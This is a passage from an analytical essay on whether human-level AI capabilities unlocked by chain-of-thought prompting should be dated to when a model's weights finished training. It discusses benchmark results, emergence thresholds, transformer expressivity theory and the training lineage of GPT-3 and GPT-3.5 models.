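We can check this by changing the examples. LaMDA 137B, another Google model, scored 6.5% on GSM8K with ordinary examples and 14.3% with the eight worked ones. When two other co-authors each wrote their own working for the same eight problems, the model scored 15.5% and 17.6%. With three sets of different problems, worked by crowd workers, it scored between 12.6% and 12.7%. If the gain had come from a particular insight in the original eight examples, it should have disappeared with most of these replacements.

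Most of the gain from worked examples remains when the single sentence replaces them. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored 93.0% with eight worked examples, 75 points above its zero-shot score. The sentence alone, with no examples and no mathematics, adds 61 points, or about four fifths of that gain. On GSM8K it adds 30 points out of 38, nearly the same proportion. Some of the remaining fifth is probably due to layout. When Kojima and colleagues used worked examples from a multiple-choice quiz on common sense, the MultiArith score was only 27.0%, far below the score with the one sentence and no examples. They take this as support for the view that models use examples mostly to infer a format.

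So for school arithmetic, the prompt supplied almost no knowledge of the task, but for some other tasks it supplied more. When Wei and colleagues tried to get models to reverse a list of five items, two co-authors failed to write a prompt that worked despite their best attempts. A third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly, and it seems strange to describe that prompt as mere encouragement. In another test, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the examples laid out the whole solution, so the model only had to repeat the steps with new letters. PaLM did a little more than that, since after seeing only two-word names it got 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names right. Wang and Zhou agree that worked examples play a "teaching" role in highly artificial tasks.

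A tool can supply even more. When Wei and colleagues had a Python program do the arithmetic in the working written by UL2, a smaller model with 20 billion parameters, the model's score on a set of easier word problems rose from 19.1% to 42.7%.

The sports test is the awkward case, because a prompt raised a model's score above a human's. The model must judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible. PaLM scored 80.5% with ordinary examples and 95.4% with worked examples, while an unaided sports enthusiast scored 84%. One worked example concerns whether João Moutinho could have caught a screen pass in the NFC championship. The answer given is that Moutinho plays soccer and the NFC championship is part of American football, so the sentence is implausible. The example therefore shows the model a procedure, which is to identify the person's sport and the event's sport and compare them.

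The facts about each new athlete had to come from the weights, but the prompt showed the steps to follow. When Wang and Zhou ran this task on PaLM-2 Large without any examples, their decoding method scored 58.0%, against 58.8% for ordinary decoding, so it found no hidden improvement. This isn't a direct test, because PaLM-2 Large is a different model from the one that beat the enthusiast. A better test would give the original PaLM the single sentence "Let's think step by step", but Kojima and colleagues didn't include the sports task among their twelve. Until someone does this, the best-known crossing by chain-of-thought prompting is weaker support for backdating than the MultiArith result, which involved no comparison with human performance. I would still give most of the credit to the weights, since knowing which sport thousands of people play is the larger part of the task.

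### Whether the weights are enough

Even if a prompt supplies nothing, the capability might not belong to the weights alone, because the model also has to write out its intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues tested what the steps do by altering them in the examples. In one version a row of dots, as long as the equation needed for the problem, replaced the working. The model then ran for extra tokens before answering but wrote nothing useful. In another version the examples gave the answer first and the working afterwards. LaMDA 137B scored as follows:

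| Prompt | GSM8K | Last letters of a two-word name | Coin flips (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 6.5% | 5.8% | 49.0% |
| Working, then answer | 14.3% | 77.5% | 99.6% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 7.2% | 50.7% |
| Answer, then working | 6.1% | 0.0% | 50.2% |

Prompting with dots, or with the working placed after the answer, did about as well as ordinary examples, or worse. The answer-first result partly supports backdating, because those prompts contain the same solved problems as the successful ones, so the facts in them evidently didn't produce the gain. It can't rule out that the examples taught a method, though, since a method is no use once the answer has been written. The result also counts against backdating, because it shows that the model needed to write its own steps before answering, and so the weights didn't hold a finished answer that the right prompt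 could draw out.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. A transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the problem is. Theorists compare a single pass to a circuit of simple logic gates whose depth stays the same as the input grows. *Let Me Think!* (2025) defines TC⁰ as the class of problems that such circuits can solve using AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates, with a width that grows only polynomially. Suppose a model is given a long list of instructions for rearranging five cups in a row. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes that finding the final order is widely conjectured to lie outside TC⁰. A model that writes down the new order after every instruction has a much easier job, because it applies only one rearrangement at a time.

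Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how much the writing adds. Let *f* be the function that the weights compute in one pass, which takes a text *x* and gives the next token. Running the model with intermediate steps means applying *f*, adding the result to the end of the text, and applying *f* again:

f⁰(x) = x, and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

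where the dot stands for joining two pieces of text. The function *f* never changes, but the range of solvable problems depends on how many steps the model may take on an input of *n* tokens:

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most the problems solvable with memory that grows as log *n*, so little or no gain |
| About *n* | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, such as tracking the five cups |
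| A polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof of the gains shows that a transformer can imitate one step of a simple computer with each token it writes. This also explains why dots should be a poor substitute. If the next token is always a dot, the text carries no intermediate result back to the first layer.

These theorems establish that the same weights can have different powers depending on how people run them, but they don't show that text-davinci-002 was incapable of solving MultiArith in a single pass. They concern inputs that grow without limit, and a school problem may need only two or three steps. The claims about what transformers can't do rest on unproven, though standard, conjectures, and the claims about what they can do assume a slightly idealised design. The theorems also describe what the best possible weights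 could compute, which may be far more than training produces.

Strictly, the capability belongs to both the weights and the procedure that runs them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists the number of intermediate tokens among a transformer's parameters, next to its number of layers. But this affects the date less than one might expect, because the procedure is the ordinary way of generating text. Whenever GPT-3 wrote a paragraph, software applied *f*, added the resulting token and applied *f* again. When the training of text-davinci-002 ended, the weights and this loop both existed, and most users lacked only a sentence that made the model use the loop to work through a problem in steps.

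The premise therefore needs rewording. A capability belongs to the weights together with a stated way of running them, and it dates from whichever came later. A capability that needs only an ordinary loop with room for a few hundred tokens dates from the weights. One that needs an elaborate scaffold built years later dates from the scaffold, as it does on Harding and Sharadin's view.

### Would old hardware deserve the credit too?

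If a better prompt justifies crediting old weights with a capability, a better program should justify crediting old hardware too. Suppose a modern chess program, running at tournament speed on a personal computer from the mid-1990s, plays better than Kasparov did. The processor hasn't changed, so by the same reasoning the crossing in chess would date from the day it was made. This is harder to dismiss than the example of a 1957 computer with unlimited time and memory, because the 1990s machine would be playing under normal match conditions.

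The best reply is that the argument for backdating requires the new technique to supply no knowledge of the task, as is the case with "Let's think step by step". The chess program supplies the rules of chess, a method of searching through moves and a way of judging positions to a processor that contains nothing about chess, so the argument doesn't apply to the processor.

A chess program plays just as well if we move it to another computer of the same speed, but if we replace the program with a spreadsheet, the computer can no longer play chess. The skill goes with the program. With text-davinci-002, the skill goes with the weights rather than the prompt. The model scores above 70% on MultiArith with each of six differently worded instructions, so the exact prompt hardly matters, but the same instruction does little or nothing for much smaller models.

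A cleverer version of the objection would backdate the crossing to the day OpenAI finished collecting the training text. That text already contained the facts and worked arithmetic from which the model learned, and the training algorithm added no knowledge of word problems. Knowledge of the task therefore can't be the only reason to choose the weights over the text. The weights are the better choice because they come after nearly all of the compute-heavy, task-relevant work. When the text was complete, pretraining, which uses most of the computing power, still had to be done, whereas going from 17.7% to 78.7% after training took one sentence and some extra tokens per question.

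The case for backdating is therefore a matter of degree, and it weakens as the prompt becomes more like a chess program. The prompt that reversed a list, which two researchers failed to write and a third managed, is a little closer to a chess program than "Let's think step by step" is. A scaffold with thousands of lines of code written for one kind of task is closer still, and at some point the model inside it is comparable to the processor that runs the chess program. The date when old hardware became fast enough is also worth knowing, because it shows how much of the delay in chess was due to software. But the crossing was possible then only for someone who could write the program, and in the mid-1990s nobody had written it.

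## Evidence that chain-of-thought prompting helps only above a certain scale

"Let's think step by step" does little or nothing for models much smaller than text-davinci-002. This makes it harder to justify backdating a crossing to a smaller or older model that nobody tried at the time. In the invented timeline that model is Alder, and whether March 2020 is a believable date depends on how large a model must be for the prompt to help and how firm that limit is.

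### The finding in 2022

Wei and colleagues tried their eight worked examples on several sizes of each model family. These are some of their scores on GSM8K (the GPT-3 models are instruction-tuned versions):

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary examples | Worked examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6% | 0.4% | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 |
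| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" puts the threshold at about 100 billion parameters, based on results that also show the technique hurting most models below 10 billion. The paper calls the effect *emergent*, meaning that nobody could have predicted the large models' success just by extrapolating from the small ones.

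*Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Li, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of fluent but illogical reasoning from OPT-1.3B, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters. The question describes a man who swats away a bee and soon faces "an entire what?", and the options include a swarm, countryside and a soft drink. The model wrote that the answer must be a swarm of bees, then that only "soft drink" describes a swarm of bees, and finally chose the letter for countryside.

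Wei and colleagues also examined 45 of PaLM 62B's mistakes. In 20 of them the model had misunderstood the question, in 18 it had left out a step, and the other 7 had faults such as repetition. One question asks how many 6-inch pieces Tracy can cut from 4 feet of wire. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B first converted the feet to inches and answered 8. Smaller models had more basic problems. They were bad at arithmetic, failed to repeat a demonstrated procedure with new letters, and often gave no answer that the scoring program could read.

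A prompt without worked examples seemed to need an even larger model. Kojima and colleagues found that "Let's think step by step" raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 2.1% to 2.4% at 8 billion parameters, from 7.0% to 10.5% at 62 billion, and from 12.5% to 43.0% at 540 billion. On MultiArith, the same prompt raised T0's score from 2.8% to 3.2% but slightly lowered the scores of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and OPT-13B. These five models had between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, and all scored below 4% with either prompt.

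*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collected thresholds of this kind for several techniques, and Wei, in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, gives a similar list. Some of the thresholds are also in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations that training took:

| Technique | Smallest model that benefited |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 100 billion parameters, or 10²³ FLOPs (68 billion parameters on Wei's own list) |
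| Instruction tuning, for tasks not in the tuning data | 68 billion parameters |
| Checking facts against supplied evidence | 7 billion parameters |
| Training a model to write intermediate results for eight-digit addition | 40 million parameters, or 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs |

Chain-of-thought prompting and the addition method both get a model to write out its steps, yet their thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,500 in parameters. A tiny model can write out the steps successfully if researchers train it to do so for one narrow kind of sum. The threshold for instruction tuning also fell quickly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* notes that other researchers got smaller models with a different design, called T5, to follow instructions too.

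### What a threshold says about a date

Even if the 2022 threshold is exactly right, it is evidence against backdating only for models below that size, and it gives no reason to doubt that a larger model had the capability when its training ended.

Within each family in the GSM8K table, only the model changes from one row to the next, and the developer had finished training every one of those models before Wei and colleagues wrote their prompt. The word "emergent" makes this easy to miss because it suggests that the ability began when somebody first saw it. Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that chain-of-thought prompting fails to improve small models, and warns that researchers may not know everything existing models can do with few-shot prompts.

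A model can also benefit from the prompt without reaching the human level. The sports test, on which an unaided enthusiast scored 84%, shows the difference:

| Model | Ordinary examples | Worked examples | Above the enthusiast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 55.1% | 75.2% | No |
| LaMDA 68B | 55.2% | 77.5% | No |
| GPT-3 175B | 69.6% | 82.4% | No |
| LaMDA 137B | 59.5% | 85.8% | Yes, narrowly |
| PaLM 62B | 72.1% | 93.6% | Yes |
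| PaLM 540B | 80.5% | 95.4% | Yes |

PaLM 8B and LaMDA 68B each gained at least 20 points but still scored below the enthusiast, so the threshold for crossing is higher than the threshold for any gain. The crossing threshold is still lower than the headline result suggests, because PaLM 62B comfortably beat the enthusiast with about a ninth of the parameters of PaLM 540B, the model usually credited with the crossing.

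LaMDA 137B is the more interesting case for backdating because Google published its paper on LaMDA in January 2022, three months before its paper on PaLM. That makes LaMDA a real counterpart to Alder, except that LaMDA was tested with the new prompt. It scored 85.8% when one co-author wrote the working in the examples, but 75.4% and 81.1% when two others wrote it, both below the enthusiast's score. The evidence for moving this crossing to LaMDA is therefore weak. The evidence for moving it to PaLM 62B is good, though that move hardly changes the date.

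### Other tasks and techniques, other thresholds

The figure of 100 billion parameters is a rough estimate. Wei and colleagues tested no GPT-3 model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the gains could begin anywhere in that 26-fold range. PaLM 62B gained 20 points on GSM8K, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only models of around 100 billion parameters benefit.

The number of parameters may not be the right measure of scale, either. With the same worked examples, PaLM 62B scored 29.9% on GSM8K, while LaMDA 137B, which is more than twice as large, scored 14.3%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that size is often confounded with other factors, such as training compute. A model can be below a threshold set in parameters but above one set in training compute. Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters, which is below a threshold of 100 billion. But it took about 5.6 ×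 10²³ FLOPs to train, according to figures in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022), and that is more than five times a threshold of 10²³ FLOPs.

The threshold also depends on the prompting technique. On GSM8K, PaLM 62B gained 20 points from eight worked examples but only 3.5 from the single sentence. Someone who tested only the sentence would have put the threshold above 62 billion parameters instead of below it. Adding a calculator lowers it further, since the 20-billion-parameter UL2 gained little on easy word problems until a program did the arithmetic.

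The effect of chain-of-thought prompting varies by task, even for the same model. PaLM 8B lost a little on GSM8K, but rose from 4.2% to 15.8% on MultiArith and gained 20 points on the sports test. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the smaller UL2 gained 17 points from worked examples, while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 lost 6. In their survey *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies*, Yu, He and colleagues (2023) argue that the method suits problems that contain all the information needed to solve them, and may hurt performance on tasks that depend on outside knowledge or fine shades of meaning.

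A lack of improvement can also mean that a model was already good. On the easiest one-step word problems, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% both with and without chain-of-thought prompting. A search for the smallest model that benefits from a technique therefore has to separate models that are too weak to use it from models that don't need it. A model that doesn't need it may have already reached human level with an ordinary prompt, in which case the technique didn't unlock a crossing that could be backdated.

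Wei, Kim and colleagues provide a harder test of the 2022 claim, using tasks from a competition for problems on which larger models do *worse*. In one task, Redefine, the model must treat numbers as text and give the first digit of "998+109". The right answer is 9, but a model that does the sum gets 1,107 and answers 1. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that small models can do neither the sum nor the real task, medium-sized ones do the sum instead of the real task, and only large ones manage to ignore the sum.

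PaLM models of four sizes received one worked example, with or without its reasoning. Models with 8 billion parameters or more benefited from the reasoning on almost all of the ten tasks on which it was tested. Redefine was an exception, where only the 540-billion-parameter model gained, by about 6 points. By contrast, on a task testing *modus tollens*, the rule that if P implies Q and Q is false, then P is false, every model had nearly perfect accuracy with the worked reasoning. This included a model with 1 billion parameters and about 500 times less training compute than the supposed threshold of 10²³ FLOPs.

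The modus tollens result is less impressive than it looks, because every question has the same logical form and a single worked example nearly demonstrates the whole method. Still, even with the same model family, technique and research group, the threshold ranges from below 1 billion parameters to somewhere between 62 and 540 billion, depending on the task. Where performance falls before it rises as models grow, a medium-sized model's failure doesn't prove that a smaller one would also fail.

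### Is the jump in the model or in the metric?

Another objection is that the thresholds come partly from how researchers score answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued this in 2023, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes their argument. A model's chance of reasoning correctly may rise smoothly with size, while its score on a metric that credits only a perfect final answer stays near zero across a wide range of sizes and then rises sharply.

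To see how, suppose a problem takes eight steps, and the model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then solves the whole problem with probability *p*⁸:

| Chance of getting one step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 0.4% |
| 60% | 3.2 | 1.7% |
| 70% | 2.4 | 5.8% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 16.8% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 43.0% |

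The average number of wrong steps falls by the same amount from each row to the next, but a plot of the share of problems solved makes this steady progress look like no progress followed by a sudden jump.

This arithmetic also explains how a technique can have a threshold without any sudden change inside the model. Suppose a model answers correctly 4% of the time with an ordinary prompt. Writing out the steps then lowers its score if its accuracy per step is 50% or 60%, and raises it from 70% upwards. In real models the score with the ordinary prompt also rises with size, but the pattern matches the GSM8K table, where LaMDA 8B's score fell and LaMDA 68B's rose. The threshold is the point where two smooth curves cross, but it is still real, because a model below it does better with the ordinary prompt.

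The objection doesn't change the date of the crossing, because the human level is also a share of problems solved. If a person solves 40% of these eight-step problems, a model needs about 89% accuracy per step to match that. A model with 80% accuracy per step solves only 17% of them, even if it looks close to the human level on another metric. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the inference from a sharp curve to an unpredictable change in the model. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that they don't say researchers should avoid all-or-nothing metrics.

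The objection does show that a low score can understate a model's ability. A model that solves 6% of the problems may be getting 70% of the steps right, so near-zero scores in the records of an old model are weak evidence that it was far from the human level.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that smoother metrics don't remove every jump. The researchers tested checkpoints from different points in training on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice exams. They measured accuracy, the probability the model gave the correct option, and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), then averages these totals over all questions. By all three measures, performance began to improve sharply only after the *pre-training loss*,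 which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text, fell below a certain level.

This is good evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that every threshold is an illusion. It isn't conclusive, because even a smooth measure of the final answer may not capture steady progress on the steps that lead to it. The experiment also compared metrics, not prompts, so it doesn't show that the chain-of-thought threshold in particular is a jump.

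A threshold in loss might predict better than a threshold in size which old models could have used a new prompt, because a small model trained on a lot of text can have the same loss as a larger one trained on less. But *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) warns that models with very different designs or training methods may not have the same abilities at the same loss.

Chance in training may also make the threshold less sharp. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes results that fall into two clusters when researchers repeat a training run with different random seeds, the numbers that set its random choices. Some runs acquire the ability and others don't, even though the average over many runs rises gradually. If so, a model near the threshold may lack an ability that another model trained the same way has, and the only way to know is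 to test the actual weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

### Small models with better training

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* found that fine-tuning on a task lets the ability emerge in weaker models. Since fine-tuning doesn't make a model larger, this suggests that size is not the real obstacle. The researchers used this shift to predict when an ability would appear under ordinary prompting in models trained with up to four times as much compute. If a laboratory's training compute grows fourfold in a year, the method could give up to a year's warning.

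They say they don't know why the shift happens. Fine-tuning might bring out an ability the model already had, in which case a small model's failure with a prompt tells us little about its weights. Or it might speed up a change that was under way but incomplete, in which case the small model lacked the ability when its original training ended. The shift is compatible with both explanations, so it doesn't settle the dispute about backdating.

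Li and colleagues show how far training can take a very small model. They used *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". The teacher, a version of GPT-3, wrote 30 chains of thought for each training question. The researchers threw away those that ended in a wrong answer and trained the student to reproduce the rest. For the student OPT-1.3B, the results on three multiple-choice tests were:

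| | CommonsenseQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Before training, ordinary examples | 20.5% | 9.7% | 2.8% |
| Before training, worked examples | 17.9% | 39.6% | 12.6% |
| After training on correct answers only | 63.0% | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| After training on the teacher's working | 67.0% | 83.8% | 67.0% |

Only part of the improvement comes from the chains of thought. On CommonsenseQA, training on the answers alone accounts for 42.5 of the 46.5 points gained over ordinary examples, and the chains of thought add only 4. Some of the student's scores before training were also far below chance, probably because it often failed to name one of the options, so part of what it learned was how to answer a multiple-choice question. The best evidence that learning to reason in steps helped comes from QuaRel, a test of reasoning about physical quantities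 such as friction, where the chains of thought added 25 points beyond training on the answers alone.

The student's reasoning improved as well. Crowd workers preferred its chains of thought to those of the untrained OPT-1.3B in 59% of comparisons, and to those of text-davinci-002, which is more than 100 times larger, in 47%. The second result isn't reliably different from a tie. On CommonsenseQA, the smaller students, down to 125 million parameters, also did better when trained on chains of thought than when trained on answers alone.

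A model with 1.3 billion parameters can therefore learn to reason in steps, at least on short questions about everyday matters. But this skill shouldn't be backdated to the original OPT-1.3B, because the distilled student is a new checkpoint trained on many thousands of solutions from a much larger model. This training wasn't possible until a capable teacher model existed. That much outside help exceeds any reasonable limit, so the training counts as having taught the student to reason in steps.

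Recent models separate size from training more clearly. Lin and Huang (2026), in *Where Larger Models Excel*, compared larger and smaller reasoning models from the same families on tests of mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming, running each model ten times:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8 billion parameters: 59.4% | 32 billion: 65.8% | 6.4 points |
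| GPT-OSS | 20 billion parameters: 59.5% | 120 billion: 66.9% | 7.4 points |

Models in one family have broadly similar training, so these differences are a fair estimate of what extra size adds. Four to six times as many parameters added about 7 points. The Qwen3 averages each have a margin of error of about 5 points, so that gap is less certain than the GPT-OSS one. In 2022, PaLM 62B scored 29.9% on GSM8K with worked examples, while PaLM 8B, about one-eighth the size, scored 4.1%. The worked examples did not improve the smaller model's score.

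Models of the same size can differ greatly in reasoning ability. PaLM 8B solved about one in 25 school-level word problems when it wrote out its steps. Qwen3-8B, which also has 8 billion parameters, averages 59% on a set of tests that includes olympiad mathematics and graduate-level science questions. We can't subtract one score from the other because the tests differ, but the newer tests are much harder, and something in the training must explain the improvement because the number of parameters can't. We can't tell from this comparison whether the cause was more text, more worked solutions in the text, distillation or reinforcement learning, since developers changed several of these at once. Li and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about data because they started every version from the same weights.

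Size still affects how well models reason. On questions that the larger model got right much more often, Lin and Huang found that it tended to start from a problem's constraints and use them to rule out possibilities, while the smaller one relied more on trial and error. (An AI model with access to the correct answers sorted the reasoning, so the descriptions may favor the larger model.) But both models benefit from writing out their steps, whereas the smaller models in 2022 mostly didn't.

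### How to state a threshold

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) says that the smallest model size needed for an ability is hard to establish, because it may vary between models and tasks. The metric and the technique also affect it. A claim about a threshold should therefore specify the technique, the task, the metric and the training recipe. The results support the claim that, in the PaLM family, eight worked examples begin to raise the share of correct final answers on GSM8K somewhere between 8 and 62 billion parameters. The broader claim that chain-of-thought prompting needs 100 billion parameters specifies only the technique, and it is false. A claim about a human-level crossing should give the model size at which the score passes the human level, which may be much larger than the size at which the prompt starts to help.

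A historian can therefore test the March 2020 date by running models like Alder, trained on similar text with similar compute, on the same test with the new prompt. If they all score far below 80 points, Alder almost certainly would have too. The success of an 8-billion-parameter model trained years later doesn't support the date, because Alder never had that training.

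## Evidence that the crossing depended on later instruction tuning

The original GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, well above the 100 billion that Wei and colleagues thought chain-of-thought prompting needed. If size were all that mattered, the right prompt could have produced results in 2020 that researchers first saw in 2022. Kojima and colleagues tested this model on MultiArith alongside two later models also called GPT-3, and the later models did much better.

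### The 2020 model and two later ones

OpenAI's name for the original model was davinci, and its names for the two instruction-tuned ones were text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. Their scores on MultiArith were:

| Prompt | davinci (2020) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3% | 8.0% | 17.7% |
| Eight ordinary examples | 8.1% | 14.0% | 33.7% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0% | 47.8% | 78.7% |
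| Eight worked examples | 44.3% | 36.8% | 93.0% |

The first column gives some support to backdating to 2020. Worked examples more than quintupled davinci's score, from 8.1% to 44.3%, but less than tripled text-davinci-002's. So chain-of-thought prompting worked on the 2020 weights, and the ordinary score understated their ability by 36 points.

Even with its best prompt, davinci scored less than half as much as text-davinci-002. Kojima and colleagues give no human score for MultiArith, so whether davinci crossed depends on where we set the human level. If that level is 40%, davinci passes and the crossing dates to 2020, but if it is anywhere between 48% and 93%, only text-davinci-002 passes. A typical adult would presumably score well above 48% on problems this simple.

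The middle column is the most useful for judging instruction tuning, because OpenAI made text-davinci-001 by tuning davinci. The tuned model scored 29 points higher than davinci with "Let's think step by step", but 7.5 points lower with eight worked examples. Kojima and colleagues ran each set of examples only once, so some of that drop may be due to chance. Tuning raised the best score by only 3.5 points, from 44.3% for davinci to 47.8% for text-davinci-001.

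A likely explanation is that davinci could follow a pattern it saw in examples but often didn't do what an instruction without examples asked. Tuning made it better at following instructions, which helps a lot when the prompt is only a question but much less when it already includes eight worked solutions.

Instruction tuning had no visible effect on small models. Kojima and colleagues also tested text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, the smaller tuned models in the same series, and none scored above 4.8% with any of the four prompts.

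Davinci's scores alone don't show what kind of mistakes it made. Kojima and colleagues looked at 50 wrong answers that text-davinci-002 gave with "Let's think step by step". They found logical mistakes in 68% of them, and put another 20% in a mixed group that included answers where the model just restated the question. If davinci mostly restated questions, a better prompt might have raised its score a lot, but it would have helped much less if davinci mostly reasoned badly.

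### The same models on reading tasks

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) compared the same three models on tasks that involve no arithmetic. It also included OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta that had no instruction tuning.

One task used made-up passages about who spends time with whom and what job each person has. A typical question asks who hangs out with a student, so the model has to find the student first and then the student's friend. In another task, the model had to combine two paragraphs while ignoring two misleading ones. The third task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Each test had 250 questions. The models saw between 6 and 32 examples, either with answers only or with an explanation before each answer. The scores before and after adding explanations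 were:

| Model | Made-up passages | Misleading paragraphs | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5% → 29.6% | 49.7% → 52.6% | 44.0% → 39.3% |
| davinci | 49.5% → 47.1% | 49.1% → 54.1% | 43.3% → 40.4% |
| text-davinci-001 | 54.8% → 58.5% | 53.2% → 58.2% | 56.8% → 41.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0% → 86.9% | 77.7% → 82.4% | 69.1% → 75.6% |

Ye and Durrett conclude that explanations substantially help only text-davinci-002, but their evidence comes mostly from the made-up passages, where text-davinci-002 gained 15 points and davinci lost 2. With the misleading paragraphs, davinci, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 all gained about 5 points. On the sentence pairs, text-davinci-002 gained 6.5 points, but its score with explanations had a standard deviation of 7.6 points across three random choices of examples.

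The scores without explanations are at least as revealing. On these, text-davinci-002 beat text-davinci-001 by between 12 and 25 points. The largest gap is partly an artefact, because Ye and Durrett built that test by mixing questions that text-davinci-001 got right with questions it got wrong, which kept its score near 50%. This does not affect the other two gaps. Text-davinci-002 was better at these tasks overall, and better use of explanations was only part of the improvement.

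Ye and Durrett noted that instruction tuning couldn't be the only reason text-davinci-002 used explanations better than earlier models, because text-davinci-001 was also instruction-tuned and was only modestly better than davinci at using them. They knew of no publication that described how text-davinci-002 differed from text-davinci-001, and they were reluctant to draw scientific conclusions from its results.

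### What OpenAI built text-davinci-002 from

Many researchers in 2022 thought that text-davinci-002 was the 2020 model with newer tuning. Kojima and colleagues, for example, distinguish it from text-davinci-001 by its tuning data. They say that text-davinci-001 used data collected through OpenAI's online service up to October 2019, and text-davinci-002 used data up to June 2021.

The first date can't be right, because OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and customers couldn't have sent it requests in 2019. The dates make more sense as the cutoff dates for each model's pretraining text. If so, text-davinci-002 was built on a model whose pretraining data included text written after the original GPT-3 came out.

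OpenAI later published an index of its models for researchers, which supports this. It put text-davinci-002 in a new series, GPT-3.5, trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. It listed code-davinci-002 as a base model and text-davinci-002 as an instruction-tuned model made from it. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) gives the same descent:

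| Model | Starting point | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | None | Pretraining |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | Instruction tuning |
| code-davinci-002 | Not disclosed | Training on text and code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Instruction tuning |

The base model for text-davinci-002 is therefore code-davinci-002. The remaining question is whether OpenAI made code-davinci-002 by training the 2020 weights further or by training a new model from scratch.

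Fu, Peng and Khot (2022), who traced the history of these models from public information, think it highly likely that OpenAI didn't build code-davinci-002 from the 2020 model, davinci. One reason is that davinci's web text ended in 2019, while code-davinci-002's training data ran into 2021. Another is that davinci could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, while code-davinci-002 could take in at least twice as many. GPT models learn a separate set of numbers for each position in the text, so davinci had learned nothing for positions beyond its limit, and stretching such a model past that limit can seriously harm its performance.

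Neither reason is conclusive. A developer can train old weights on new text, and can extend the positions with enough further training. Fu and colleagues also speculate that code-davinci-002 might be larger than davinci.

The dating question doesn't depend on whether OpenAI started from the 2020 weights. Even if it did, it then trained them on a large amount of newer text and code, which produced a different checkpoint that didn't exist in 2020. Someone who reads that "GPT-3" scored 78.7% in spring 2022 and counts from GPT-3's release date will get an elicitation lag of nearly two years, but the lag for text-davinci-002 is eleven months at most.

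### How much credit the tuning deserves

With eight worked examples, text-davinci-002 scored 49 points higher than davinci on MultiArith. We can't attribute all of that gap to instruction tuning, because OpenAI had also changed the underlying model. It had added newer text and a lot of code to the training data, and may have used more computing power or a larger network.

A fair test of the tuning would compare code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 on the same problems, but Kojima and colleagues didn't run code-davinci-002. Fu and colleagues report that it was better than text-davinci-002 when the prompt contained examples and worse when it didn't. They add that code-davinci-002, when prompted with complex chains of thought, had the best results of any model at the time on important mathematics tests such as GSM8K.

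This matches the pattern between davinci and text-davinci-001, and suggests that tuning contributed little or nothing to the 93.0% that text-davinci-002 scored with worked examples, and may have lowered it. Tuning probably contributed more to the 78.7% the model scored with "Let's think step by step". However, Fu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had also given code-davinci-002 some instruction tuning, although OpenAI calls it a base model. If they are right, the comparison shows only the effect of the last round of tuning.

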